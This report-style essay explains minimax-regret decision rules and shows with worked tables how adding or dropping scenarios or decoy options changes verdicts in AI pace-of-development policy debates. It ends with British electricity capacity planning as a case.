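# How advocates shape the scenarios and options in AI policy debates, and what that does to minimax-regret verdicts

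## What is minimax regret, and what does it need before it can give an answer?

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when nobody can say with confidence how likely the possible futures are. For each option, an analyst works out how far it would fall short of the best available choice in each future, and takes the largest shortfall as its score. The analyst then picks the option with the lowest score. Researchers have proposed the rule for flood defences, waste management and the siting of facilities, and economists have applied it to climate policy. British electricity planners, who call it "least worst regret", have used it for real investment decisions.

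Before anyone can calculate any regrets, someone has to list the futures to consider and the options available, and different lists can produce a different answer. This matters in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), where some people want development to go faster, others want it slowed or stopped, and both groups write their own scenarios and policy proposals.

### Decisions without agreed probabilities

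Ordinary risk analysis begins with probabilities, but planners often have none that everybody accepts. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of home heating in Britain. By 2040 many homes may burn hydrogen, or heat pumps may have taken over. The outcome depends on government action, technology and changing attitudes, and Anderson and Zachary see no reasonable way to put probabilities on the alternatives. Planners call it deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision cannot agree on probabilities for the possible futures.

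The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921, between risk that people can measure and uncertainty that they cannot. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks AI may involve the second kind. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and sees no basis for an answer. He also concedes that uncertainty this complete is pretty rare in regulation, since officials can often say at least that a risk lies between 1 and 5 percent. A person who trusts even a rough range of probabilities has less reason to adopt a rule that ignores them, such as minimax regret.

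### The rule and a worked example

A scenario is a description of one way the future could go, and the decision maker cannot control which scenario happens. The scenario set is the full list of scenarios in an analysis, and the option menu is the full list of policies. Each pairing of an option with a scenario has a payoff, a number for how good the result would be. An option's regret in a scenario is the payoff of the best option on the menu in that scenario minus the option's own payoff.

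The statistician Leonard Savage published the rule in 1951. Write *u*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of option *a* in scenario *s*, *A* for the option menu and *S* for the scenario set. Minimax regret then selects the option *a* that solves

$$\min_{a \in A} \; \max_{s \in S} \; \Big[ \max_{b \in A} u(b,s) - u(a,s) \Big]$$

The bracketed term is the regret of *a* in *s*. The maximum over *S* gives the largest regret *a* could have, and the minimum over *A* gives the verdict, which is the option whose largest regret is smallest. A scenario in which an option's regret is largest is a deciding scenario for that option, since it alone determines the option's score.

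Suppose a government must choose one of three policies on AI development: Accelerate, Staged (proceed in steps, each conditional on safety tests), or Restrict. Advanced AI turns out to be easy to keep safe in the Benign scenario and dangerous in the Hazard scenario. The numbers below are invented.

| Option | Payoff in Benign | Payoff in Hazard | Regret in Benign | Regret in Hazard | Largest regret |
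|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 100 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Staged | 70 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Restrict | 40 | 80 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The best payoff in Benign is 100, so Staged falls 30 short there and Restrict falls 60 short. The best payoff in Hazard is 80, so Accelerate falls 70 short and Staged falls 30 short. Staged's largest regret is therefore 30, compared with 60 for Restrict and 70 for Accelerate. That makes Staged the minimax-regret verdict, although it is not the best option in either scenario.

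### How it differs from maximin and expected value

Maximin is an older and simpler rule that selects the option whose worst payoff is best. In the example the worst payoffs are 10, 50 and 40, so maximin also selects Staged. Suppose the Hazard scenario brings an extra loss of 20 points that no AI policy could have prevented, so that the payoffs there become −10, 30 and 60. The worst payoffs are now −10, 30 and 40, and maximin switches to Restrict. Minimax regret still selects Staged, because the extra loss hits every option equally and cancels in the subtraction, leaving the regrets unchanged.

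Planners value minimax regret because it focuses on the scenarios in which their choice makes a difference. Anderson and Zachary describe a disaster scenario in which every option does badly and the options barely differ. A planner who looks only at the worst absolute outcome will choose based on those tiny differences, and may give up large gains in every other scenario. Using regret also spares the planner from estimating costs unrelated to the decision, such as that of hydrogen pipes when the question is how many power stations to build.

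Maximin can require giving up large benefits to avoid a much smaller loss. Sunstein imagines a new technology that, compared with a ban, would bring net benefits of 2 billion dollars a year at best and lose 10 million at worst. Maximin requires the ban. The ban's maximum regret is 2 billion dollars and permission's is 10 million, so minimax regret favors permission. Sunstein also favors permission, but he gets there by roughly weighing the harm in the worst case against the losses from avoiding it. He warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. If the worst case is catastrophic, though, minimax regret can just as easily favor the ban.

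Anderson and Zachary tested the two rules on random problems with two scenarios and three options, drawing every cost independently between 0 and 1. Choosing by worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and choosing by worst regret gave 0.329. This is at most mild support for minimax regret, because the gain is only about 4 percent and the comparison treats the two scenarios as equally likely, which is the kind of assumption that deep uncertainty rules out.

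Where probabilities exist, the standard method is expected value, which multiplies each payoff by the probability of its scenario and adds the results. If *p* is the probability of Hazard, Accelerate is worth 100 − 90*p*, Staged 70 − 20*p* and Restrict 40 + 40*p*. Accelerate has the highest expected value when *p* is below about 43 percent, Restrict when it is above 50 percent, and Staged only between those values. An analyst who put the chance of Hazard at 20 percent and still followed minimax regret would choose Staged, with an expected payoff of 66, over Accelerate, with 82. Minimax regret gives the same verdict whatever *p* is. Its supporters see that as its main attraction, but a critic who thinks the evidence on *p* is decent will see it as the main defect.

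Minimax regret also has a procedural attraction. Public decisions can make or break individual firms, so officials want a clear-cut method that protects them from suspicions of favouritism. Because minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, lobbyists have none to dispute.

Theorists have not settled whether a rational person may use minimax regret. In 1954 Savage himself published axioms under which a decision maker must act as if maximising expected utility with some set of personal probabilities. Minimax regret implies no such probabilities, so it must break at least one of these axioms. Most conspicuously, it breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding or removing a third option not change the ranking of two others. The economist Jörg Stoye has since proposed eight different axioms that together permit only minimax regret. Someone's view of the rule therefore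 depends on which axioms they find compelling. Even so, according to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the statistical theory of policy choice, minimax is the most widely used approach in theoretical work on the subject, usually with regret as the measure.

### What the analyst has to supply

The formula does not specify how to choose *A*, *S* or *u*. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, for example, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) created 42 scenarios by pairing each of six prominent climate models with each of seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent a year. (A discount rate sets how much less a future cost counts than a present one.) For each scenario, they computed the path of emission cuts that would be best if that scenario were true. Those 42 paths and a policy of doing nothing made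 up a menu of 43 options. The minimax-regret policy corresponded to a low discount rate of 2 percent and kept warming below 2°C for most of the weights they tried on costs and damages.

This is a disciplined way to list options, because they follow mechanically from the scenarios. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) also pairs candidate policies with the states of the world for which they are optimal. But people still made the important choices, including how many models to use (six) and the highest discount rate to consider (7 percent). The discount rate is also partly a moral question about what the present owes to later generations, so some of the 42 "futures" differ in their ethical assumptions as well as their physical ones. DeCanio and colleagues deliberately include a range of rates to handle disagreement over values without choosing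 a side.

In 2003, the US Office of Management and Budget instructed federal agencies to present a range of plausible scenarios when they could not quantify the odds. In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, Farber (2022) complains that the instructions gave agencies no guidance on how to develop those scenarios and very little on what to do with them. Farber includes runaway AI among the catastrophes whose likelihood may be impossible to calculate.

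Minimax regret also needs every outcome measured on a single scale on which differences are meaningful, because a regret is the difference between two payoffs. DeCanio and colleagues could express both the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming as lost world output. An analyst of AI policy would have the harder task of putting faster medical progress, lost jobs, a rival state's military lead and human extinction on the same scale.

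Minimax regret also requires scenarios that do not depend on the decision. Anderson and Zachary assume this, as well as a single decision at one point in time, but they acknowledge that real decisions can be self-reinforcing. The first assumption is awkward in AI policy, because one government's decision to accelerate may bring about the scenario "a rival country races ahead."

### Formal use in AI policy so far

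Acceleration here means the position that AI development should go faster or with fewer limits, and restriction means the position that it should be slowed, paused or tightly limited. Many people hold neither. Dean Ball, lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously, yet in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin he favoured "robust" measures that "we're unlikely to regret", such as work that makes today's products more reliable and also helps guard against catastrophe. He was using "regret" in its everyday sense, without calculating it from a table.

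No published study appears to have worked out a full regret table for the pace of AI development, with named scenarios, named options and a payoff in every cell. The closest example is an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, which applies minimax regret to a country deciding whether to honour a global pause or secretly defect from it. The worst regret from pausing comes if an adversary defects, reaches superintelligence first and leaves the country permanently subordinate. The worst regret from defecting comes if others catch the country and punish it with sanctions or military strikes. The writer assumes that the gain from reaching superintelligence first is astronomically large and the punishment is bounded, and concludes that defecting minimises the maximum regret. The essay uses symbols for these quantities but gives no numbers, and it relies on ranges of probabilities,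 whereas Savage's minimax-regret rule uses no probabilities.

A commenter objected that the list of outcomes left out one in which the AI systems win and every country loses, including the defector. The writer granted that the model assumes winning has positive value, and that adding this outcome turns the prize into a lottery. If defecting can end in the loss of everything and a pause would have prevented it, then defecting also carries an enormous regret, and the verdict depends on which regret is larger. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, another informal piece, compares the worst case of pausing with the worst case of continuing, finds a misaligned system in use in both, and concludes that they tie.

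Some formal economic models of AI's pace guard against the worst case without using minimax regret. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator facing a firm that may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. It proves that a cap on how much the technology can scale up in each period, revised as evidence arrives, gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn. This is maximin in form, but it starts from an agreed probability that the technology is harmful. The deep uncertainty is therefore about the firm and doesn't cover how dangerous the technology is, which is mostly what advocates of acceleration and restriction argue about.

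Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, comes closer to that argument. Gan's regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling and to limit delay to twelve months, without knowing how productive safety research will be. In the main scenario, safety knowledge must cut the final model's danger by a factor of about 57. At the assumed productivity, that takes at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety, and the deadline allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. At a somewhat higher productivity, one policy that keeps both leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not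 measurements. Gan reports risk and customer value separately and declines to convert one into the other. That choice is defensible, but it means nobody can compute regret from the results without first deciding what a catastrophe is worth in lost services.

Other work is further from calculating regret. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends Robust Decision Making, which tests strategies against hundreds of plausible futures to find where they fail, but uses it to argue for better crisis planning among AI companies and governments, not to compare faster with slower development. Gibson and Tang, at the Harvard Kennedy School, discuss how hard it is to assess AI regulation when its costs and benefits are uncertain and the risk may be nearly existential. Advocates of acceleration and of restriction have published many futures and options in forecasts,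 manifestos and draft policies. An analyst could put these in a regret table, but the advocates did not write them for that purpose, so any verdict drawn from them would be a reconstruction.

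## What can an advocate change by adding or dropping a future or an option?

In the worked example, Staged won with a largest regret of 30, against 60 for Restrict and 70 for Accelerate. An advocate who cannot change any of those payoffs can still switch the verdict to either Accelerate or Restrict by adding just one scenario or just one option. The payoffs below are invented, like the earlier ones.

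### Adding a future

An advocate of acceleration might add a Rival scenario, in which a hostile country takes the lead in AI unless development at home runs at full speed.

| Option | Payoff in Rival | Regret in Benign | Regret in Hazard | Regret in Rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 90 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Staged | 14 | 30 | 30 | 76 | 76 |
| Restrict | 5 | 60 | 0 | 85 | 85 |

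Accelerate now wins, although its score is still 70. The Rival scenario has only pushed the other two options past it.

An advocate of restriction might instead add Late Hazard, a future in which AI systems pass every early safety test and become dangerous only after they have spread everywhere. In that future, the tests that Staged relies on catch very little.

| Option | Payoff in Late Hazard | Regret in Benign | Regret in Hazard | Regret in Late Hazard | Largest regret |
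|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 2 | 0 | 70 | 78 | 78 |
| Staged | 15 | 30 | 30 | 65 | 65 |
| Restrict | 80 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Restrict wins, again with the score it had at the start.

An option's regret in a scenario depends only on the payoffs in that scenario, so adding a scenario doesn't change the regrets in the existing ones. Each option's new largest regret is the larger of its old largest regret and its regret in the added scenario. Adding a scenario can therefore never lower an option's largest regret, and it can displace the current winner only if it raises the winner's largest regret.

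An advocate therefore gains nothing by listing the same catastrophe five times under different names, whereas an analyst who averaged over the list with equal weights would count that catastrophe five times. Adding a future in which every option does equally badly also has no effect, because every regret in it is zero.

The advocate needs a future in which the favoured option is best and every other option trails it by more than the favoured option's current score. The gap must exceed 70 for Accelerate and 60 for Restrict. Any option can win this way, however poor it looks in the existing scenarios, because minimax regret puts no limit on the payoffs in a new one. The method also does not use probabilities, so a future that both sides give a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as much as one they both expect.

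The verdict also depends heavily on the size of the payoffs. Staged would have stayed ahead in both tables if its payoff in the new scenario had been above 20, instead of 14 or 15. Two people could agree that a hostile rival belongs on the list of scenarios and still reach different verdicts, because they disagree about how badly a staged programme would do against it.

Dropping a scenario can lower an option's score but never raise it. Accelerate has zero regret and wins outright if the analyst drops Hazard, and the same is true of Restrict if the analyst drops Benign.

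### Adding an option that nobody will choose

The next example keeps the two original scenarios but adds an option. An advocate of acceleration proposes a Perfect Crash Programme, an all-out national effort that would bring very large gains if AI turned out to be easy to keep safe.

| Option | Payoff in Benign | Payoff in Hazard | Regret in Benign | Regret in Hazard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
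| Accelerate | 100 | 10 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Staged | 70 | 50 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Restrict | 40 | 80 | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Perfect Crash Programme | 170 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The crash programme loses, with a largest regret of 80, but adding it changes the verdict from Staged to Accelerate. An advocate of restriction can get the opposite result by adding a Flawless Treaty, a worldwide agreement that every country obeys.

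| Option | Payoff in Benign | Payoff in Hazard | Regret in Benign | Regret in Hazard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 100 | 10 | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| Staged | 70 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Restrict | 40 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Flawless Treaty | 20 | 150 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The crash programme and the treaty are decoy options: neither wins, but each changes which other option does. They do this by raising the best payoff available in a scenario, which raises every existing option's regret there by the same amount. The crash programme adds 70 to all three regrets in Benign. Accelerate's score stays the same because it comes from Hazard, and its regret in Benign rises only from 0 to 70. Staged had a regret of 30 in both scenarios, so its score rises by the full 70.

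An added option therefore changes the regrets of the others only if it is strictly best in at least one scenario. A copy of an existing option changes nothing, and neither does a dominated option, meaning one that some other option matches or beats in every scenario. In experiments on human judgment, by contrast, the typical decoy is an inferior version of the product that the seller wants people to buy. Such a decoy is dominated, so minimax regret can never reproduce its effect, as *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out.

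An option added to shift the verdict to another option must also not have too high a payoff. With a payoff of 0 in Hazard, the crash programme shifts the verdict from Staged to Accelerate only if its payoff in Benign is between 140 and 180. Below that range Staged still wins, and above it the crash programme itself wins.

Removing options can be just as effective. Without Staged, Restrict wins because its maximum regret is 60 and Accelerate's is 70, so an advocate of restriction gains if everyone describes the choice as racing or stopping. Ruling out Accelerate also helps Restrict, even though Accelerate was not going to win. The best available payoff in Benign falls from 100 to 70, which cuts Restrict's regret there from 60 to 30, and Restrict ties with Staged.

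### How far the trick generalises

Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly best in one scenario can be made the winner by adding a single new option. Let *y* be the favoured option and *k* the scenario in which it is strictly best, and choose a number *T* at least as large as *y*'s regret in any other scenario. The new option's payoff in *k* is *T* higher than *y*'s. In every other scenario its payoff is no higher than that of the best existing option, and in at least one it is more than *T* lower. The largest regret for *y* is then exactly *T*. Every other existing option has a lower payoff than *y* in *k*, so its regret there exceeds *T*. The new option's regret also exceeds *T* in the scenario where it falls more than *T* short, so *y* wins.

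Anderson and Zachary's formula sets *T* to the smallest of the scenarios' best payoffs minus the lowest payoff in the table. In the worked example, *T* is 80 − 10 = 70, which produces the crash programme's 170 and the treaty's 150. The formula gives the crash programme a payoff of 10 in Hazard, which would tie it with Accelerate, so the table above uses 0. The formula can also make *T* too small when *y* does very badly in some other scenario, but a larger *T* always works, so the result holds.

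If an option is strictly best in some scenario, an advocate can make it win by adding another option, but this condition isn't necessary. Staged is not best in any scenario. When the Rival scenario is included, Accelerate leads with a maximum regret of 70, and Staged follows with 76. Adding an option that yields 90 in Hazard and does badly elsewhere raises Accelerate's maximum regret to 80, so Staged wins. Only a dominated option can't be made to win this way, because a higher benchmark raises its regrets and those of the option that dominates it by the same amount.

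All these cases violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that a third option must not affect the ranking of two others. Anderson and Zachary show that combining the regrets in some way other than taking the largest avoids this problem only if it brings probabilities back in. They consider every rule that scores options by a continuous, non-decreasing function of their regrets, when there are at least three options. Any such rule that satisfies independence ranks the options exactly as expected cost would for some set of probabilities.

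The proof uses the benchmark effect, in which improving a third option in one scenario can raise the regrets of the other two by the same amount. Independence requires the ranking of those two to stay the same. In the worked example, Staged has regrets of (30, 30) and ranks ahead of Accelerate with (0, 70). Adding 70 to both options' regrets in Benign changes the pairs to (100, 30) and (70, 70). Independence requires Staged to remain ahead, but minimax regret now ranks Accelerate first. A function that preserves the ranking under every possible shift must have flat, parallel contours, which makes it a weighted sum of the regrets. None of the weights can be negative, and after rescaling they add up to one, so they are mathematically equivalent to probabilities. A probability-weighted sum of regrets differs from expected cost only by a constant that is the same for every option. Anyone who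 wants to decide by regret therefore has to accept either probabilities or a verdict that depends on which options are included.

Dependence on the menu can also make preferences cyclic. Anderson and Zachary describe such a cycle, and the following payoffs produce it.

| Option | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| y | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| z | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With only two options, minimax regret selects the one with the biggest winning margin in any single scenario. Option y beats x because it leads by 2 in scenario A and trails by only 1 in B and in C. In the same way, z beats y and x beats z. When all three are available, they tie. If a committee compared two of them and then compared the winner with the third, it would always choose the third, so whoever set the order of the comparisons could make any of the three win.

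### When the options are packages of projects

Planners often choose a set of projects rather than a single policy. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three possible projects, where the cost of a set is the sum of its projects' costs. A negative cost is a saving.

| Scenario | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −2 | −2 |

There are eight possible packages, from building nothing to building all three. If Z is unavailable, the minimax-regret choice is to build X and Y, with a largest regret of 1. If Z is available, the choice is Y alone, with a largest regret of 2. Planners don't build Z in either case, but its availability determines whether they build X.

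The change comes from scenario C. Without Z, the best choice there is to build Y, which saves 2. With Z available, the best choice is to build Y and Z, which saves 4. This higher benchmark raises the regret of the X-and-Y package in C from 1 to 3, so Y alone, with a regret of 2, becomes the safer choice. A competitor of the firm behind X would therefore have a reason to propose Z even if it didn't expect to build it. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who use minimax regret to choose among projects from several firms are vulnerable to this kind of gaming.

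Splitting or bundling decisions can also change the answer. In another of their examples, a project costs 3 in scenario A and nothing in scenario B, while going without it costs nothing in A and 4 in B. Considered alone, the project wins because its largest regret is 3, against 4 for going without it. A second project with identical costs would also win on its own. If planners consider both together, the largest regret is 6 for building both, 8 for building neither, and 4 for building just one. They therefore build one, although they would have approved each separately and neither project affects the other's costs.

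### Why a long list may come down to two scenarios

Many decisions involve choosing an amount, such as how many power stations to build, rather than picking from a list of options. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, shows that when the decision is a single number, two scenarios can determine the minimax-regret choice, no matter how many are on the list. The result requires that planners can choose any value in some range and that the cost in each scenario is a convex function of that value. Convexity means, roughly, that the cost rises faster the further the value moves from its best level.

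Plotting the regret in each scenario against the setting of the dial shows why. Each curve falls to zero at the best setting for its scenario and rises on either side. The largest regret at any setting is the height of the highest curve there, and the minimax-regret choice is the setting where that height is lowest. Except in special cases, this is where a rising curve crosses a falling one. The best setting is lower in one of these two scenarios and higher in the other, so moving the dial either way increases the regret in one of them. An analyst could redraw or delete the other curves without changing the verdict, as long as none of them rose above the crossing point at that setting.

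If the scenarios' regret curves are symmetrical bowls that differ only in position, the minimax-regret verdict is halfway between the best settings for the two outermost scenarios. Suppose the setting is the permitted pace of AI development, from 0 to 100, and the best pace is 10 in one outermost scenario and 90 in the other. The verdict is 50. An advocate who gets the 90 scenario replaced by one where the best pace is 70 lowers the verdict to 40, even if the best pace is 60 in twenty other scenarios.

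With more than one dial, more scenarios can matter, but not many more. Anderson and Zachary prove that for *n* dials there are always *n* + 1 scenarios or fewer that give the same verdict as the full list. They need three conditions:

- The permitted combinations of settings form a convex set, so that any blend of two permitted combinations is also permitted.
- The regret functions are quasiconvex, which means that the settings that keep regret in a scenario below any given level form a region without holes or dents.
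- The best setting is unique for every subset of the scenarios.

The argument for one dial extends to several. At the verdict, any change to the dials must raise regret in at least one deciding scenario. With one dial, two scenarios can block both directions. With two dials it takes at most three scenarios, and with *n* dials at most *n* + 1. The verdict of an analysis with three dials and a hundred scenarios would therefore depend on no more than four of the scenarios.

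Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Energy system planning using minimax regret*, told a workshop on energy markets that the scenarios that matter tend to be extreme. Extreme scenarios are usually unlikely, so in many cases minimax regret replaces an arbitrary choice of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

Yes-or-no decisions don't meet the conditions, and more scenarios can affect their verdicts. In an appendix, Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects and five scenarios in which the verdict is to build nothing. Dropping any one scenario changes the verdict to build a different set of projects, so someone allowed to drop one could choose among five new verdicts.

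### How other rules respond to the same moves

Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst payoff, gives the same verdict after three of the four additions to the worked example. With the Rival scenario added, the worst payoffs are 10 for Accelerate, 14 for Staged and 5 for Restrict, so Staged still wins. The two decoys have worst payoffs of 0 and 20, well below Staged's 50, and adding them doesn't change the other options' worst payoffs. Only Late Hazard changes the verdict, from Staged to Restrict. An advocate can therefore still change a maximin verdict by adding a scenario, but only if it gives some option a new worst payoff, and adding an option can't shift the verdict from one existing option to another.

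Expected value with fixed probabilities gives the same protection against decoys. Each option's score depends only on its own payoffs, so a new option can win but cannot change the order of the others. If the chance of Hazard is 45 percent, Staged leads the original menu with an expected payoff of 61. The Perfect Crash Programme would score 93.5 and the Flawless Treaty 78.5, so either would win if added. This makes unrealistic options harder to slip in. Adding the Flawless Treaty would make a treaty that nobody ever breaks the recommended option, and its sponsor would have to explain how to get one. In a regret table, the treaty can change the order of the other options without anyone proposing to adopt it.

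Adding a scenario still matters under expected value, because the analyst has to give it a probability and lower the others. Suppose the chance of Hazard is 20 percent, so Accelerate has the highest expected value, 82. If the analyst adds Late Hazard and scales the other probabilities down in proportion, Restrict overtakes Accelerate only once Late Hazard's probability reaches about 30 percent. Under minimax regret, listing Late Hazard is enough to put Restrict ahead. An advocate who wants to use Late Hazard to change an expected-value verdict has to argue that it is likely, and opponents can contest that with evidence.

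Some theorists combine regret with sets of probabilities, as a compromise for people who trust a rough range but not a single number. Under this approach, adding an option can still change how the existing ones rank. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012), an agent making a delivery chooses between carrying on and checking the goods first. Adding an option with twice the gains and twice the losses of carrying on makes carrying on rank above checking, because its largest expected regret is then 10,000 and that of checking is 14,999. The new option is not chosen. As with the crash programme, adding a bolder version of a risky policy makes the original look moderate by the standards of the rule.

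*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) shows how dropping an option can change a player's preferences between the remaining ones. A player who minimises maximum regret, and knows only that an opponent's move has a probability between 25 and 100 percent, is indifferent among three of four actions. When one of those three becomes unavailable, the player is no longer indifferent between the other two. This effect does not occur when the player uses the same sets of probabilities to maximise the lowest expected payoff, so it comes from measuring regret and not from leaving the probabilities vague.

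A defender of minimax regret also cannot always point to a set of probabilities that would justify its verdict. Anderson and Zachary show this with three options whose costs across three scenarios are (4, 3, 3), (0, 5, 2) and (5, 0, 0). Minimax regret selects (4, 3, 3), since its largest regret is 4 and the others' is 5. No probabilities, including equal ones, give (4, 3, 3) the lowest average cost. The example also refutes the occasional assumption that a rule treating all scenarios alike must resemble one that gives them equal weight.

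### Is dependence on the menu a defect?

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff described a case in which minimax regret selects the third of four strategies, but selects the second if the fourth becomes unavailable. He considered this a very serious objection to the rule, because he thought an undesirable strategy should have no influence on the choice among the rest. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, replies that Chernoff gave no argument for this axiom beyond intuition, although some later theorists, including Ken Binmore, have shared that intuition. For Manski the important question is whether violating the axiom harms the decision maker. When the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other option is at least as good in every scenario and better in some. Amartya Sen had argued in 1993 that nobody can judge a choice rule by such axioms without considering the context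 of the decision.

Another reply, found in Stoye's axioms for minimax regret, is to keep the independence requirement but limit it to cases in which the rule can satisfy it. One axiom applies when no option's outcome depends on the scenario. Another, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls Independence of Never Strictly Optimal Alternatives, applies when, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good as the new one. The new option may then be chosen, but if it isn't, the original choice must stay the same.

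This is a reasonable account of what "irrelevant" might mean. If a crash programme could deliver 170 in the Benign scenario, a government that chose Staged would be giving up 100 points there instead of 30, and it seems fair to count that against Staged. But the argument depends on the programme being feasible. A government can sign a treaty but cannot choose to have every other government obey it, and it doesn't give up 100 points by failing to choose an option it never had. Stoye's axioms exclude harmless additions, such as duplicates and dominated options, but allow the ones an advocate would want to make.

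Manski notes that decision theorists commonly take the choice set as predetermined, while the list of possible states is ultimately subjective. That approach is sensible for a theory of how one planner should choose, but neither it nor the replies to Chernoff cover the case in which people with a stake in the outcome decide what goes into the choice set. Zachary, who is interested in practical planning, calls the dependence on the choice set a "dubious property" and finds it somewhat illogical.

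Anyone who rejects minimax regret on these grounds still has to choose among rules with faults. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight properties a rational criterion should have and reports that none of the commonly used criteria has them all. A refined version of minimax regret has all eight, but only for certain kinds of decision problem.

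### What limits the advocate

An advocate who wants a particular verdict needs to know the payoffs, including those that other people will assign to the new entry. The four additions above work because one person chose all the numbers. In practice, an advocate may propose a future and leave independent analysts to estimate how each option would fare in it. If they put Staged at 25 in the Rival scenario, the addition fails to produce the verdict the advocate wanted. If they put the crash programme's Benign payoff at 190, higher than its sponsor expected, they end up recommending it, even though it is the worst option if the Hazard scenario occurs.

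An advocate who cannot write the list of futures may still be able to lengthen it by withholding evidence. *Identification Design* (Rosenthal 2025) models a researcher who shows a policymaker accurate but incomplete data about a treatment. The policymaker then considers every state of the world consistent with the data. In one example, the success rate in the full data is 25 percent without treatment and 12.5 percent with it, so the policymaker declines to treat. If the researcher leaves out one characteristic of the patients, the data are consistent with more states of the world. The worst-case success rate is then 5 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it, so a policymaker who compares worst cases will treat.

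The result is weaker for minimax regret. Rosenthal shows that a researcher who reveals nothing useful can make any treatment a minimax-regret choice, but only by making all the treatments tie at the highest possible regret. The researcher then needs the policymaker to break the tie in favor of the treatment the researcher prefers. A policymaker willing to choose by lottery can avoid this, because a lottery over all the treatments has a lower maximum regret than any single treatment. Rosenthal adds that policymakers rarely choose policies at random.

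Opponents can also add scenarios or options of their own. If the Rival and Late Hazard scenarios are both on the list, the largest regrets are 78 for Accelerate, 76 for Staged and 85 for Restrict, so Staged wins again. If both decoy options are on the menu, Staged wins with a largest regret of 100, against 130 for Restrict and 140 for Accelerate. The opposing additions happen to leave the verdict unchanged here, but the two scenarios cut Staged's lead from 30 points to 2, and either side could overturn it with another scenario.

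Each further scenario has to be more extreme than the last to change the verdict. At the start, an advocate of Restrict needed a future in which the other options trailed it by more than 60. After both additions, the gap must exceed 85. If payoffs run from 0 to 100, no regret can exceed 100. Once every option has a scenario in which its regret is 100, all the options tie under minimax regret and further scenarios have no effect.

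## What happened when British electricity planners used minimax regret?

People with different interests have argued over the list of scenarios in British electricity planning for more than a decade. The system operator, which keeps supply and demand in balance, has used minimax regret for decisions about how much generating capacity to buy in the capacity market and which transmission grid reinforcements to start in the coming year. In the capacity market, power stations and other suppliers receive a yearly payment for promising to be available when supply is tight.

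National Grid did this planning until the National Energy System Operator (NESO) took over. Ofgem, the energy regulator, reviews the method used for the grid. An independent Panel of Technical Experts has checked the capacity figures for the government since 2014.

### Calculating how much capacity to buy

Zachary reworked National Grid's 2015 calculation for the winter of 2019–20, using the company's own data. National Grid had 19 cases. Five were main scenarios, four of its own and one from the energy department. The other 14 were "sensitivities", variants with a changed assumption such as a cold winter or low demand. For each case *i*, the yearly cost in pounds of buying *x* megawatts of capacity was

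$$C_i(x) = 17{,}000 \times E_i(x) + 49{,}000 \times x$$

Here *E* is the expected amount of energy, in megawatt-hours, that customers would go without. National Grid valued each lost megawatt-hour at £17,000 and assumed that a megawatt of new capacity costs £49,000 a year. Buying more capacity increases spending on capacity but reduces the cost of lost energy. An extra megawatt pays for itself if supply would otherwise fall short for more than 49,000 ÷ 17,000 = 2.88 hours a year, which is close to the government's reliability standard of 3 hours.

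National Grid then calculated regrets for only 19 amounts of capacity, each just enough to meet the reliability standard in one of the 19 cases, so whoever chose the cases also chose the options.

The recommended capacity was 47.9 gigawatts (GW). When Zachary allowed any amount of capacity, minimax regret gave 47.8 GW, the point where the regret curves of two sensitivities cross. One was Slow Progression Low Demand, which needed little capacity, and the other was Consumer Power Cold, which needed a lot. Both were minor variants rather than main scenarios, but they determined the result, and the other 17 cases had no effect on it.

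In that year the choice of rule made little difference. Assigning equal probabilities gives 47.7 GW across the five main scenarios and 48.0 GW across all 19 cases. National Grid left the energy department's scenario out of its final analysis because its advice had to be independent of government. Leaving it out raises the two figures to 48.0 and 48.1 GW but does not change the minimax-regret answer. Zachary attributes the close agreement to the cases being spread fairly evenly between the extremes.

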